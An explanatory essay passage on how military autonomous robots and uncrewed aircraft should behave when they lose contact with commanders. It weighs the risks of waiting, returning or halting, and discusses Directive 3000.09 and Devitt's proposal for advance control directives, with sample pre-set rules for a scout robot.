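Stopping can be dangerous in the field, even though it is the safest choice in a laboratory. In a convoy on a narrow road, one halted truck blocks everyone behind it, possibly under fire. A robot carrying a wounded soldier cannot wait long for advice. Even an empty scout takes a risk by standing still. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of being hit each minute it waits at the bridge, and a 12 percent chance over the whole trip back. If it waits ten minutes for an answer that never comes and then returns, its total risk is about 28 percent, compared with 12 percent if it had left at once. Waiting makes sense only if an answer is likely and worth the extra danger.

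Returning has its own risks. The Tornado was flying home by the published procedure when a friendly battery shot it down, and its crew did not know that the transponder had failed. An uncrewed jet whose radio has failed may have lost its transponder too.

An enemy can also exploit any fixed fallback. If every robot halts when it loses contact, the enemy can use a jammer to choose where the robots stop. If they all return home, jamming removes them from the enemy's route.

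Predictable behaviour still matters a good deal to friendly forces. Search notes that traditional aircraft follow a fixed set of pre-approved actions when they lose contact, so everyone knows beforehand what they will do, and that software that improvises may be less predictable. One solution is to let the software improvise while someone can ask what it is doing, and have it follow a fixed plan when no one can. For armed machines, Directive 3000.09 already sets part of that plan, since a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its limits and gets no further input must break off. The plan also needs to specify where an aircraft goes after it breaks off.

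### Instructions given in advance

In *Advance Control Directives*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders take responsibility in advance by deciding, while they have time to think, what a machine may do when events move too fast for a person to follow or so slowly that nobody could stay alert. The proposal is modelled on the document in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer speak for themselves.

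For the scout, a sergeant could settle a good deal before it leaves:

- It waits ten minutes at most, and two if anyone shoots at it.
- If the sergeant does not answer, it asks the platoon leader.
- It may use the ford until 15:00 if the water is less than 40 centimetres deep.
- An approval lapses after two minutes, or sooner if the gap changes.

The time limit on the ford also helps other people. Artillery officers who know about it can avoid firing on the far bank until 15:00, or until they know where the robot is, even if nobody can reach the robot.

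Instructions cannot include facts that arise after contact is lost. If a ceasefire begins at 14:30 or friendly troops enter the village, the robot will continue under its old orders until those orders expire. A shorter time limit on the orders reduces that danger, but it also makes the robot end its mission sooner when nothing has changed.

The robot also has to recognise when an instruction applies. It cannot obey a depth limit if it cannot measure depth, or avoid checkpoints if it cannot tell a checkpoint from a group of traders. The sergeant could write a broader rule, such as staying off the bridge whenever anyone is on it. That would protect the people there, but it would also let a few villagers, or enemy soldiers in civilian clothes, keep the robot off the bridge for as long as they stayed there.
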